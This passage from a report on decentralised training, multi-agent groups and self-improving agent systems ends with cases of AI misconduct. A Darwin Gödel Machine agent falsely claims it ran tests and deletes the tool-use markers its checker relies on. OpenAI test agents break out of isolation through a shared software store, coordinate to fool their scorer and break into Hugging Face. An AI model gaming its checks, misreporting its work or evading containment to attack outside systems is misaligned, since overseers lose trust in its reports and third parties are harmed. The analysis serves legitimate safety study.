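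Pluralis had even more control. It ran all the machines in the first and last stages, which held 30% of the run's computing power, and four machines in each of the other five. Only its machines calculated the averages. Contributors needed short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could remove anyone by not renewing theirs. Pluralis also had copies of every stage and could have put the model together, so Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever has all the weights was true only of the contributors. They acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope to remove the need for a central organiser.

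### Rules that depend on finding data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the data centres where companies train the most capable models. A training run spread over many sites could still fall under a law that applies above a certain amount of computing, but inspectors would have trouble finding it. Covenant's 20 participants could each have used one server in a different country, and none would have stood out.

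Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could put some models beyond the reach of such rules. At present, the largest models that could escape them are about the size of Covenant-72B. A network as large as Folding@home would raise that limit to about the scale of GPT-4. Even if the networks stop growing, models below the limit will get more capable, because the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

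So far, internet runs have been easy to find because their organisers need strangers to join. Pluralis published a live dashboard, and Covenant's participants registered on a public blockchain. Regulators could deal with such a run by going to its organisers, wherever the machines were. That would not work for a group that already controlled enough machines, because it would not need to advertise.

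## Experiments in which a group of agents learns from its own work

INTELLECT-2 learned from attempts that its contributors' machines made separately. Agents can also work on a problem together, exchanging messages and settling on one answer, and then train on what they produced. This is better than separate attempts only if a group can do things its members cannot do alone. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether groups can do this, and whether a group can train a better successor on its own work.

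### Comparing a group with independent agents

Four agents that exchange messages for three rounds use far more tokens than one agent working alone. If the group scores higher, the reason may simply be that it cost more. He and colleagues therefore convert a group's cost into a number of independent agents:

*n* = tokens the group writes / average tokens one independent agent writes

They then compare the group's accuracy with three figures:

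- One agent: the accuracy of a single agent.
- The vote: the accuracy of a majority vote among *n* independent agents.
- Pass@*n*: how often at least one of those *n* agents is right.

The made-up table below shows three independent agents on five questions. Agents that get the same question wrong all give the same wrong answer.

| Question | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote | At least one right |
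| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The agents average 53%, the vote gets 60% and pass@*n* is 80%. A perfect judge, who picked the right answer whenever an agent had given it, would also get 80%, because every agent got question 5 wrong. No way of selecting among independent answers can beat pass@*n*, so a group that beats it has produced right answers that its members would not have reached separately.

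How hard this is depends on how good the agents are alone. If each agent has a chance *p* of getting a question right, then:

pass@*n* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With four agents, pass@*n* is 99.8% if *p* is 80%, but only 18.5% if *p* is 5%. A group therefore has almost no room to do better when its agents are capable, but plenty when they rarely succeed alone.

Pass@*n* leaves out the comparison with a single agent that gets all the tokens and thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026) made that comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

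### When every agent sees the same information

He and colleagues tried three existing ways of organising agents on six benchmarks in which every agent had access to the same material. In one the agents debated, in another they shared a running record of their work, and in the third a coordinator handed out subtasks. None beat the vote on any benchmark. On a set of graduate-level science questions, four debating agents with 27 billion weights each scored 89.9%, while pass@*n* for the same number of tokens was 94.8%. On a benchmark of software repairs, groups of eight smaller agents scored 17 percentage points lower when they debated than when they voted.

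Most messages gave their readers no new information, and confident agents could outvote the only one that was right. The researchers beat the vote by having a 27-billion-weight model choose among the answers of 9-billion-weight agents, which added 4 to 13 points on four benchmarks. Because a larger model chose the answers, this gain is weak evidence about the value of discussion.

Tran and Kiela explain why discussion should add so little. An agent that has seen everything relevant to a question can compose a message only from what it has seen, so the message may lose information but cannot add any. The agent could also write the same message to itself and answer from that, so at its best it does at least as well as a second agent that reads only the message.

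The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it has seen, but real models often overlook details in long texts. It also considers only information, not the effort of working out what follows from it. A proof, for example, adds no information to its axioms but saves the reader a great deal of effort. Groups might therefore still help, and experiments are needed to measure how much. With a limit of 500 tokens for reasoning, Tran and Kiela's single agents averaged 39.0% on questions that need several linked facts, and the best kind of group averaged 38.0%. At 100 tokens, groups averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but models hardly reason at all with so few tokens.

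### When each agent holds different facts

The results change if no agent has all the information. He and colleagues used HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions based on a problem that psychologists have studied in human groups since the 1980s. For example, a committee has to choose between three sites for a hospital. The facts that everyone knows favour one site, but each member also knows something that the others don't, and together these private facts favour a different site. Committees tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so they choose badly. The table shows how four 27-billion-weight agents did.

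| Method | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | Pass@*n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared message board | 0.369 | 8.6 | 0.700 |
| Two-round debate | 0.688 | 8.8 | 0.703 |
| Three-round debate, with a hint that members know different facts | 0.841 | 11.1 | 0.732 |
| Forwarding facts only | 0.959 | 6.2 | 0.649 |

The agents did best when they could share only their private facts. In the debates, agents sent each other conclusions based on part of the evidence, and the recipients adopted these instead of the facts they lacked.

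Beating pass@*n* is easier here than it looks, because each independent agent has only its own share of the facts and usually chooses the wrong option, however many copies try. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget got 0.942. Forwarding therefore made up for splitting up the facts, but barely improved on that single agent.

This would still be useful if no agent could hold all the facts. He and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, using questions whose answers are scattered over many documents. Each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to open all the relevant documents. Groups that divided the reading according to a plan scored 86% to 93%, while pass@*n* was around 16%. However, the researchers chose the action limit themselves and kept only questions that a single agent mostly failed under it.

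Knowledge would be split more naturally in the hypothetical network of 10,000 machines, because each machine does different work during the day. These results suggest that the machines should send each other descriptions of what happened, without their interpretations.

### What coordination costs

In another experiment with HiddenBench, He and colleagues let the agents decide which of them would read what. Each of four identical agents could read one message or give that right to another agent. In about a third of the games, one agent collected enough rights to read every fact and became a hub for the group, although nobody had told the agents to form one. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 0.496 to 0.677.

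The agents used many tokens to organise themselves. The group used as many as 21 independent agents, whose pass@*n* was 0.801. A hub that the researchers designed reached 0.863 with as many tokens as 11 agents. When the agents had an extra round for planning, their accuracy rose to 0.822, but they used about two-thirds of their tokens on coordination (26% waiting for the hub and 41% negotiating). Whether agents formed hubs also depended on the model. Of six models, only the 27-billion-weight one formed them regularly. One other did so in 4.5% of games, and the remaining four never did.

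Settling the organisation in advance took far fewer resources. The same model read the rules and wrote instructions for its own group that described a hub. Groups that followed the instructions scored 0.879 and used about the same resources as 9 agents. Because they ran the independent agents in a separate batch, He and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive. Even so, it suggests that a network could work out a good arrangement once and keep it in its scaffold, so that its agents no longer have to negotiate one.

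Coordination can also make agents perform worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, all with the same computing budget. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

The best result came from financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news, and a coordinator combined their findings. The worst came from a planning task in the game Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three steps. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

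Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is less certain than the range of results. The statistical effect behind it weakened when they accounted for having only six benchmarks, and on one set of office tasks a group did 6% better even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems a better guide. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) likewise argues that using a group needs to be justified when agents work for a user.

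### Adding more agents

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if trends in hardware, investment and efficiency lasted another decade, developers could run about ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run now. Experiments on whether extra copies are useful have involved far fewer copies than that.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns that a group takes to finish a task:

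turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, while single agents averaged 7. With the average budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent can use about 670 tokens per turn, while ten agents could use only about 31, or roughly one sentence. In separate runs with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven agents, and the stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals.

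In a growing network, though, the budget would grow too, because every new machine brings its own computing power. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) let the budget grow. Running 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much as running 64, but the quality score rose only from 0.964 to 0.967. About 45% of the 256 agents decided they had nothing to add and stayed idle.

The comparison used the easiest of four levels of task, on which 64 agents already scored close to the maximum of 1, so it cannot show that larger groups are useless. Groups of 32 and 64 scored only 0.614 on the hardest tasks, which would have been a better test for 256 agents. Dochkina also used another language model to score the work and reports no single-agent score for comparison.

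Her results on organisation are more informative. Sixteen agents that worked one after another, each reading the finished work of those before it, scored 0.875. When a coordinator assigned their roles, they scored 0.767. In a smaller trial, agents that first announced their intentions did worse than under both of these arrangements. As in HiddenBench, agents gained more from completed work than from plans or opinions.

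One result does favour larger collaborations. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. Several agents work on separate parts of a proof and share their progress. Giving one copy of this system more computing was better than running two independent copies until about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that work in sequence, the switch came at about 22 calls. Proofs probably suit groups because software can check each part, so an agent can build on another's result without trusting its judgement. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the same choice mathematically, with emphasis on how quickly a single agent improves with more computing. If it stops improving early, adding agents becomes the better use of the budget.

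### How a group trains its successor

In the second part of their study, He and colleagues had groups produce training data for the next version of the same model. In one experiment, four copies of a 9-billion-weight model solved Blocksworld problems, which ask for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers named the experiment after PlanBench, a planning benchmark, but generated their own problems and excluded any that appear in it. One generation of training went like this:

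1. The agents attempt fresh problems. Each drafts a plan, checks it, revises it after reading the others' drafts, and then reviews the others' plans anonymously. The group submits the plan with the best reviews.
2. A simulator carries out each plan and accepts those that reach the goal.
3. The researchers' program trains several candidate models on the accepted plans, starting from the current weights.
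4. It ranks the candidates on 300 other problems and rejects any that have become worse in specified ways, such as using many more tokens.
5. The best candidate and the current model both attempt 800 problems that no earlier round has used.
6. If the candidate's lead is at least 1.645 times its margin of error, it becomes the next generation. Otherwise the current model stays.

Step 5 uses fresh problems because, if the program reused the same ones, it would eventually pick a candidate that did well on them by luck. With the threshold in step 6, a candidate that is no better than the current model should pass only about one time in 20.

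| Generation | Group | One agent's final plan | Any of the four right | Answers cut off at the token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.613 | 0.423 | 0.683 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.860 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.937 | 0.707 | 0.937 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.773 | 0.950 | 27% |

The group's accuracy rose from 0.613 to 0.950, and every generation beat its predecessor on the fresh problems. The base model often ran out of tokens before it finished, so some of the improvement may come from shorter reasoning instead of better planning. The agents also improved individually. The accuracy of their first drafts, written before they saw each other's work, rose from 0.371 to 0.672. He and colleagues did not train a single agent on its own plans for comparison, so the PlanBench results cannot show that working as a group was necessary.

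### Evidence that the group itself improved

On HiddenBench-style problems, accuracy rose from 0.509 to 0.886 over five generations. A shorter run, which did include a single-agent control, reached 0.836 in three generations. The control agents trained on work they had done alone, with the same limits on tasks and tokens. They improved too, but four of them working together stayed far behind the collectively trained group, partly because agents that never receive a message cannot learn how to share facts.

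A related test by He and colleagues separates the two kinds of improvement better. They trained the same model on similar problems, then gave single agents all the facts. The agents' accuracy was 0.927 before and 0.926 after one generation. On problems that both versions could solve alone with all the facts, the accuracy of groups whose members held different facts rose by 18 percentage points. The model had become much better at pooling information across its copies without becoming better at making the decisions.

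However, the researchers had partly built that lesson into the training. For these problems, the program accepted an agent's opening message only if it included every private fact and took no position, which is very close to the fact-forwarding method that had already done best. In the five-generation run, the program accepted an answer if at least three of four copies of the base model gave the same answer when they had all the facts. No person labelled the answers, but the group in effect learned to match a base model that had better information.

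The clearest evidence that one generation helps the next comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The base model scored zero out of 25. After six generations of training on its predecessors' best games, it scored about 4.5. A control that kept training on the games of one fixed generation levelled off at 2.9. The difference arose because better players produced better training games.

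Across the three benchmarks, the groups made four, five and six successive gains, but the last two in Hanabi are doubtful. The program released a Hanabi candidate if its lead exceeded one standard error, which would happen by chance about one time in six even if the candidate were no better. The fifth and sixth generations led by only 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors.

### Rewarding agents for a joint result

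A simulator can check each plan separately, but often there is only a joint result, and the training program has to work out how much each agent contributed. In a study of this problem by He and colleagues, groups of agents search software documentation for contradictory passages. In a simplified version of their example, the group gets 1 point for each real contradiction it finds and loses 0.25 points for each false claim.

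| Agent | Claims | Own score | Team score | Shapley credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Real contradictions X and Y | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | X and one false claim | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Three false claims | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

Together the agents found two contradictions and made four false claims, so the group gets 1 point. If each agent receives its own score, agents 1 and 2 both get full credit for X. If everyone receives the team score, agent 3 gets a reward for being wrong. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages how much an agent adds to the group's score over every order in which the agents could have joined. The agents who found X therefore share the credit for it, every agent loses credit for its own false claims, and the credits add up to the group's score.

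The choice of training score made a large difference when the researchers trained groups of four small agents to find contradictions in documents. Before training, 33% of the contradictions the agents reported were real. That share fell to 12% when they trained on their own scores and 15% when they trained on the team's, but rose to 58% when they trained with a version of Shapley credit. The groups still found only 9% of the contradictions in the documents, up from 6%.

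The agents that trained on their own scores more than doubled their performance when working alone, but their groups got worse. A doubtful claim can be worth the risk for one agent, but the group's report includes the doubtful claims of all four. A network that trained every night on each machine's successes could get worse in the same way, while tests of individual machines showed only improvement.

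### How far the group improves itself

The four agents in each group are copies of one model with the same weights, so a new generation replaces them all at once. The groups therefore pass the shared-learning test, but trivially. The experiments do not show how thousands of machines in different places would combine what they learned.

The groups satisfied more of the own-signal test than INTELLECT-2 did. They learned from their own work, and in the HiddenBench-style runs the base model also wrote the problems and supplied the reference answers. But people decided what kind of problem the model should write and how the program would check the answers.

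The compounding test gives a mixed result. The Hanabi control shows that later generations benefited from earlier ones. In the longer HiddenBench-style run, the compute needed for a game also fell from the equivalent of 14 independent agents to 8, so the next round of training data takes less compute to collect. But the gains shrank. On PlanBench, the lead fell from 0.295 in the first generation to 0.021 in the fourth. He et al. attribute this to a shortage of suitable problems, since a group learns most from problems that it solves only some of the time. That explanation fits PlanBench, where the score was near its maximum, better than Hanabi, where progress had almost stopped at 4.5 points out of 25.

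The groups fail the reflection test because people wrote the training loop and none of the agents could change it. This limit mattered in Hanabi, where, after the first generation, four rounds in a row produced no successor. The researchers found that early candidates had learned to lose fewer lives by playing fewer cards, because the program that chose the training games had filtered out every uncertain play. The loop could reject the candidates, but it had no step that could find the fault in its filter.

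## Experiments in which systems change how they improve

Unlike the agents that learned Hanabi, some experimental systems can edit part of their own improvement procedure, so they come closer to passing the reflection test.

### From proofs to tests

The theoretical ideal is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change would increase its expected reward. It searches for these proofs while it works on its task, and it can rewrite even the proof search. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. For example, to prove that a reworded prompt will help an agent fix more bugs, the machine would need a complete mathematical description of a language model with billions of weights, and of bugs that nobody has reported yet.

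The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It improves the scaffold of a coding agent and leaves the language model unchanged. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe the procedure:

1. An archive starts with one coding agent.
2. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
3. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, then writes an instruction for one general improvement.
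4. The parent follows the instruction by editing a copy of its own code.
5. The program tests the edited copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive keeps weak agents because a change that doesn't help yet may be useful in combination with a later one. The rule for picking parents therefore has to give them a chance. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, each agent gets this weight:

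weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − average of the top three scores))) × 1 / (1 + number of children)

The table applies the rule to four made-up agents.

| Agent | Score | Children | Chance of becoming the next parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 19% |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 32% |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 34% |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 15% |

Agent A scores best, but the program has already tried four variations on it, so the untried agent C is more likely to come next.

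Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the share of tasks it solved on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Ren and colleagues explain that this kind of search has become practical because a language model can propose changes that at least make sense. Earlier self-modifying systems had to look for improvements among low-level instructions or raw weights, where almost every change is useless.

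The agent got better at improving itself only because its task was also programming. An agent that fixes other people's code more reliably will probably edit its own more reliably too. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not have made it better at editing its own code. The prompt in step 3, which determines what kind of improvement to look for, never changed, and the researchers had written it for coding agents.

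### Making the improver editable

A second system could improve that prompt, but nothing would improve the second system, and adding a third would leave the third with the same problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by putting two agents into one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the improver (their "meta agent") edits the whole program, including itself.

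A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and the number and order of its calls to the language model. It cannot change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change the rule for picking parents. The first improver was deliberately crude, with a command line, a file editor and an instruction that was little more than "Modify any part of the codebase".

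Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns. Agents practised writing reward functions for walking, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows the median score of five runs on tasks the agents had not practised on.

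| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The system with a fixed improver could still rewrite the task agent, but it kept the crude first improver and did much worse, so being able to change the improver mattered. Hyperagents' lead over the version with handwritten instructions was small enough to be due to chance. Starting with almost nothing, hyperagents seem to have built an improver about as good as one that people had designed for the job.

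The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review also overstates what the agents learned. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. During one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so the gain from judging papers was closer to 20 points than 70. Zhang and colleagues also did not control for the possibility that the language model had memorized some of the decisions, which are public.

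The result on the robot task is harder to dismiss. The obvious formula rewards height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Jumping would get it higher, but it first has to crouch, which this formula penalises. Hyperagents nearly always found formulas that made the robot jump, while the system with handwritten instructions often found ones that only made it stand.

### Transfer to a new task

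The improver in these runs gave itself tools that nobody had asked for, including a record of every version's scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one run, version 55 was 63% accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many of them. By version 66, accuracy had dropped to 52% because the agent was accepting 94% of papers. The improver concluded in its notes that words such as "fair" and "recognize" in the prompt had made the agent lenient. It replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection and told the agent to reject borderline papers.

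Tools like these should also be useful for other tasks. To test this, the researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them the new job of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each improver and let it revise the task agent for 50 rounds. They also carried over each half of the hyperagent separately.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
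| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Agents from the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with handwritten instructions gained nothing on the new task, so what they had learned was specific to the old ones. The improver's benefit on the new task is the best evidence here that a system can get better at improving in general. It also meets the compounding test in a limited sense, because work on one task made later work on another easier.

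The transferred improvers had a head start but ended with little advantage. In longer runs of 200 rounds, with the improver free to change again, hyperagents from earlier runs reached an accuracy of 0.64, while those that started from scratch reached 0.61. This difference could be due to chance. The frozen improvers had already reached 0.63 after 50 rounds, so the extra rounds and the freedom to keep editing the improver added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be why. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

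The researchers also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the system reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the system's own rules and 0.53 with the researchers' handwritten formula above. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and there is no sign that the system could improve on the researchers' formula.

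A run of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens, including 51 million to test the agents. A network that improved itself this way would therefore use much of its computing power to find out which changes worked. The comparisons are based on the number of rounds rather than the amount of computing, and later agents can call the model more often in each round, so some of the gains may come from using more computing power.

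### Learners that divide the work

Hyperagents keep an archive of alternatives, and each new version descends from one parent. A dispersed network would also need to combine what different machines learned at the same time. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that does this with text. Its solvers carry out tasks, and its learners revise the instructions, skills and memory that the solvers use. A skill is a short guide to a kind of work that an agent loads when needed. The same language model serves as both solver and learner.

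The system first prepares by reading the documents it will work with, writing a guide to them and practising on tasks it makes up. It then learns from real tasks:

1. A top-level learner divides the training tasks by topic among child learners, which may divide them again.
2. Each child learner sends out solvers in parallel, one per task.
3. It reads the feedback and the solvers' records, works out why they failed and edits the skills and instructions.
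4. It tries the failed tasks again, together with some that had gone well, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.
5. The top-level learner merges the children's versions, removes duplicates, settles conflicts and checks a sample of tasks again.
6. It also reads the records of how the children learned and saves notes for itself, for example on work that two of them did twice.

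As in DiLoCo, groups work separately for a while and then combine their changes. DiLoCo can average two sets of weights, but written skills can't be averaged. If one learner writes that a signed contract is the best evidence and another writes that internal memos are better, a language model has to decide when each rule applies. Skills are text files much smaller than the weights, so slow connections would hardly matter. Models of different designs could in principle read the same files, although Zhu and colleagues built a separate collection for each model.

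Recursa was tested on the files of a fictional law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 documents. A typical task is to find the latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which forbids the seller to look for other buyers. Before learning, one model considered only clauses with that heading and picked a deal from May 2025. After learning, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what each clause prohibited and found the right deal, from June. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for its task.

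The learners trained on 150 tasks, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version completed with each of two models. "One learner" means that a single learner handled all 150 training tasks.

| Version | DeepSeek, several learners | DeepSeek, one learner | Qwen, several learners | Qwen, one learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
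| Before learning | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| After preparation | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Round 1 | 48 | 39 | 46 | 32 |
| Round 2 | 55 | 37 | 43 | 35 |
| Round 3 | 43 | 40 | 46 | 30 |
| Round 4 | 52 | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Round 5 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 37 |

Zhu and colleagues' main results, 55% with DeepSeek and 46% with Qwen, are each model's highest test score from any round. A developer would have to choose a round without seeing the test scores. Choosing the round that did best on the training tasks gives 48% with DeepSeek and leaves Qwen at 46%. DeepSeek's gain over the untrained system then shrinks from 25 points to 18, which is still large for a system whose weights never changed.

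Dividing the work among several learners seems to have helped. Averaged over the five rounds, they scored about 9 points higher than a single learner with DeepSeek and 10 points higher with Qwen. However, the comparison is based on equal numbers of rounds, and several learners working in parallel may use more computing per round than one.

Almost all the progress came in the first round, when the child learners worked separately and the top-level learner merged their results. In the other four rounds, the top-level learner revised the merged version on all 150 tasks together, and the scores moved up and down without a trend. A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so much of this movement is probably noise. If the learners' notes on their own learning had made them better at learning, the later rounds should have gained more. There is no sign of that in the results,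 so Recursa is at most a weak pass on reflection. It can change how it divides tasks and looks for faults, but it follows a fixed cycle of solving, editing and merging that the researchers wrote.

Preparation reduced the work needed for later tasks more than it improved the answers. With DeepSeek, it cut both the steps per task and the text the model had to read by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues warn that the whole system still needs substantial computing.

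People also contributed a lot before any learning began. With a third model, an agent in Recursa's handwritten scaffold completed 35% of the tasks on the original criteria, while a simpler agent in an earlier published test completed 22%. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that engineers can still improve results about as much by designing a scaffold as the system can by learning within it. People also wrote the grading criteria, which a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, applied. The claim that Recursa improves without help from a stronger model therefore covers the revisions but not the grading.

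### Improving the scaffold or the weights

Both hyperagents and Recursa improve the scaffold. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo, while weight changes are slower but more stable, and they benefit many tasks at once. A new skill works as soon as an agent loads it, and a person can check it against the documents it came from.

The disadvantage is that a better scaffold can only make better use of the same model. Better instructions may help an agent find a contract, but the model still has to understand the relevant clause, and it has to reread the instructions for every task. Zhu and colleagues hope eventually to train models on the knowledge their system collects, which would store that knowledge in the weights. The groups in He and colleagues' experiments already did something similar by training on their own solutions. But those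 groups could not change their training procedure, and hyperagents could change their improvement procedure but not their weights. A network that could change both its weights and how it improves could pass on both a better model and a better way of learning.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, connected the two indirectly. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and includes the best ones in later prompts. Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Through AlphaEvolve, Gemini models helped to speed up the training of later versions. Google DeepMind reported that the system had made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

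A 23% speedup in one calculation saved only 1% of the whole training run, which shows why such savings compound slowly. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for about one-twentieth of the run. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To save more, the system would need to find similar savings throughout the training process, and each would need its own reliable test. People chose which program AlphaEvolve should speed up and supplied the scoring, so it passes the compounding test to a small degree but not the reflection test.

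### When a system exploits its score

All these systems keep whatever raises a score, so they may find a way to raise it without doing the work. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where some coding agents claimed to have run tests that they had not run. Its developers set the system to work on the problem, with a score based on markers of real tool use in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the checker with nothing to compare the claims against. The developers had told it not to change the markers, and they discovered the removal because they kept a record of every modification.

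Hyperagents could not edit their evaluator or see the final test tasks, and they ran in isolated containers without general internet access. Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding the test tasks does not stop a system from exploiting the training tasks. It only makes the exploitation easier to detect, because an agent that has learned to cheat on the training tasks should do worse on the final test. This check fails if the training and test tasks share the same flawed scoring.

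The risk is greater when a model judges its own work. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own answers at the bottom. In the papers they survey, self-improvement is stronger when the feedback is better. They also report that models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgement.

A wrong score can also do damage without cheating. While studying Recursa's failures, Zhu and colleagues found that 46 of the benchmark's 2,623 criteria contradicted the task or the firm's documents. Under one criterion, an internal memo counted as evidence of certain loan terms, but the signed agreement containing the same terms did not. A learner that trusted this criterion would have taught every solver to prefer the memo. The researchers themselves corrected the criteria by consulting the documents again.

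A system that could change its own scoring might have corrected the memo rule without help, but the coding agent that removed the markers could have used the same ability to delete the check. Zhang and colleagues did not let their system edit its scoring, partly for safety, but they list scoring among the parts that later versions might be able to edit.

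## Large groups of agents that share messages but not weights

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the loop in which the agents learned. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing built a way of working together that nobody had planned, and used it to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Test runs don't change a model's weights, so anything this group learned had to pass through text and files.

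### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that most agents that began looking for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks.

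OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there. The main message board began late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

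The agents were trying to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The board spread their mistake as efficiently as it spread useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

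### What the agents taught each other

About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent over its notes, and the new agent then directed work by hundreds of others. METR examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had worked on an assignment that came from the new agent, directly or through other agents.

The agents also changed how they communicated. On 9 July one of them created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later another agent independently created one because the main list had become too long, and told others how to use it. Other agents then copied the idea, one of them seven minutes after another mailbox appeared. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

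Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have reached. For example, agents normally stop running when they submit an answer, so they could not observe their own scoring, but a few left programs behind that reported back to the board.

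It is harder to say whether the group did better than the same number of isolated agents, the comparison He and colleagues used, because nobody ran that control. By 13 July the group had not found the general-purpose cheat it was looking for. The agents also overwrote each other's work and circulated wrong predictions. METR's researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

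### The simulated mathematics conference

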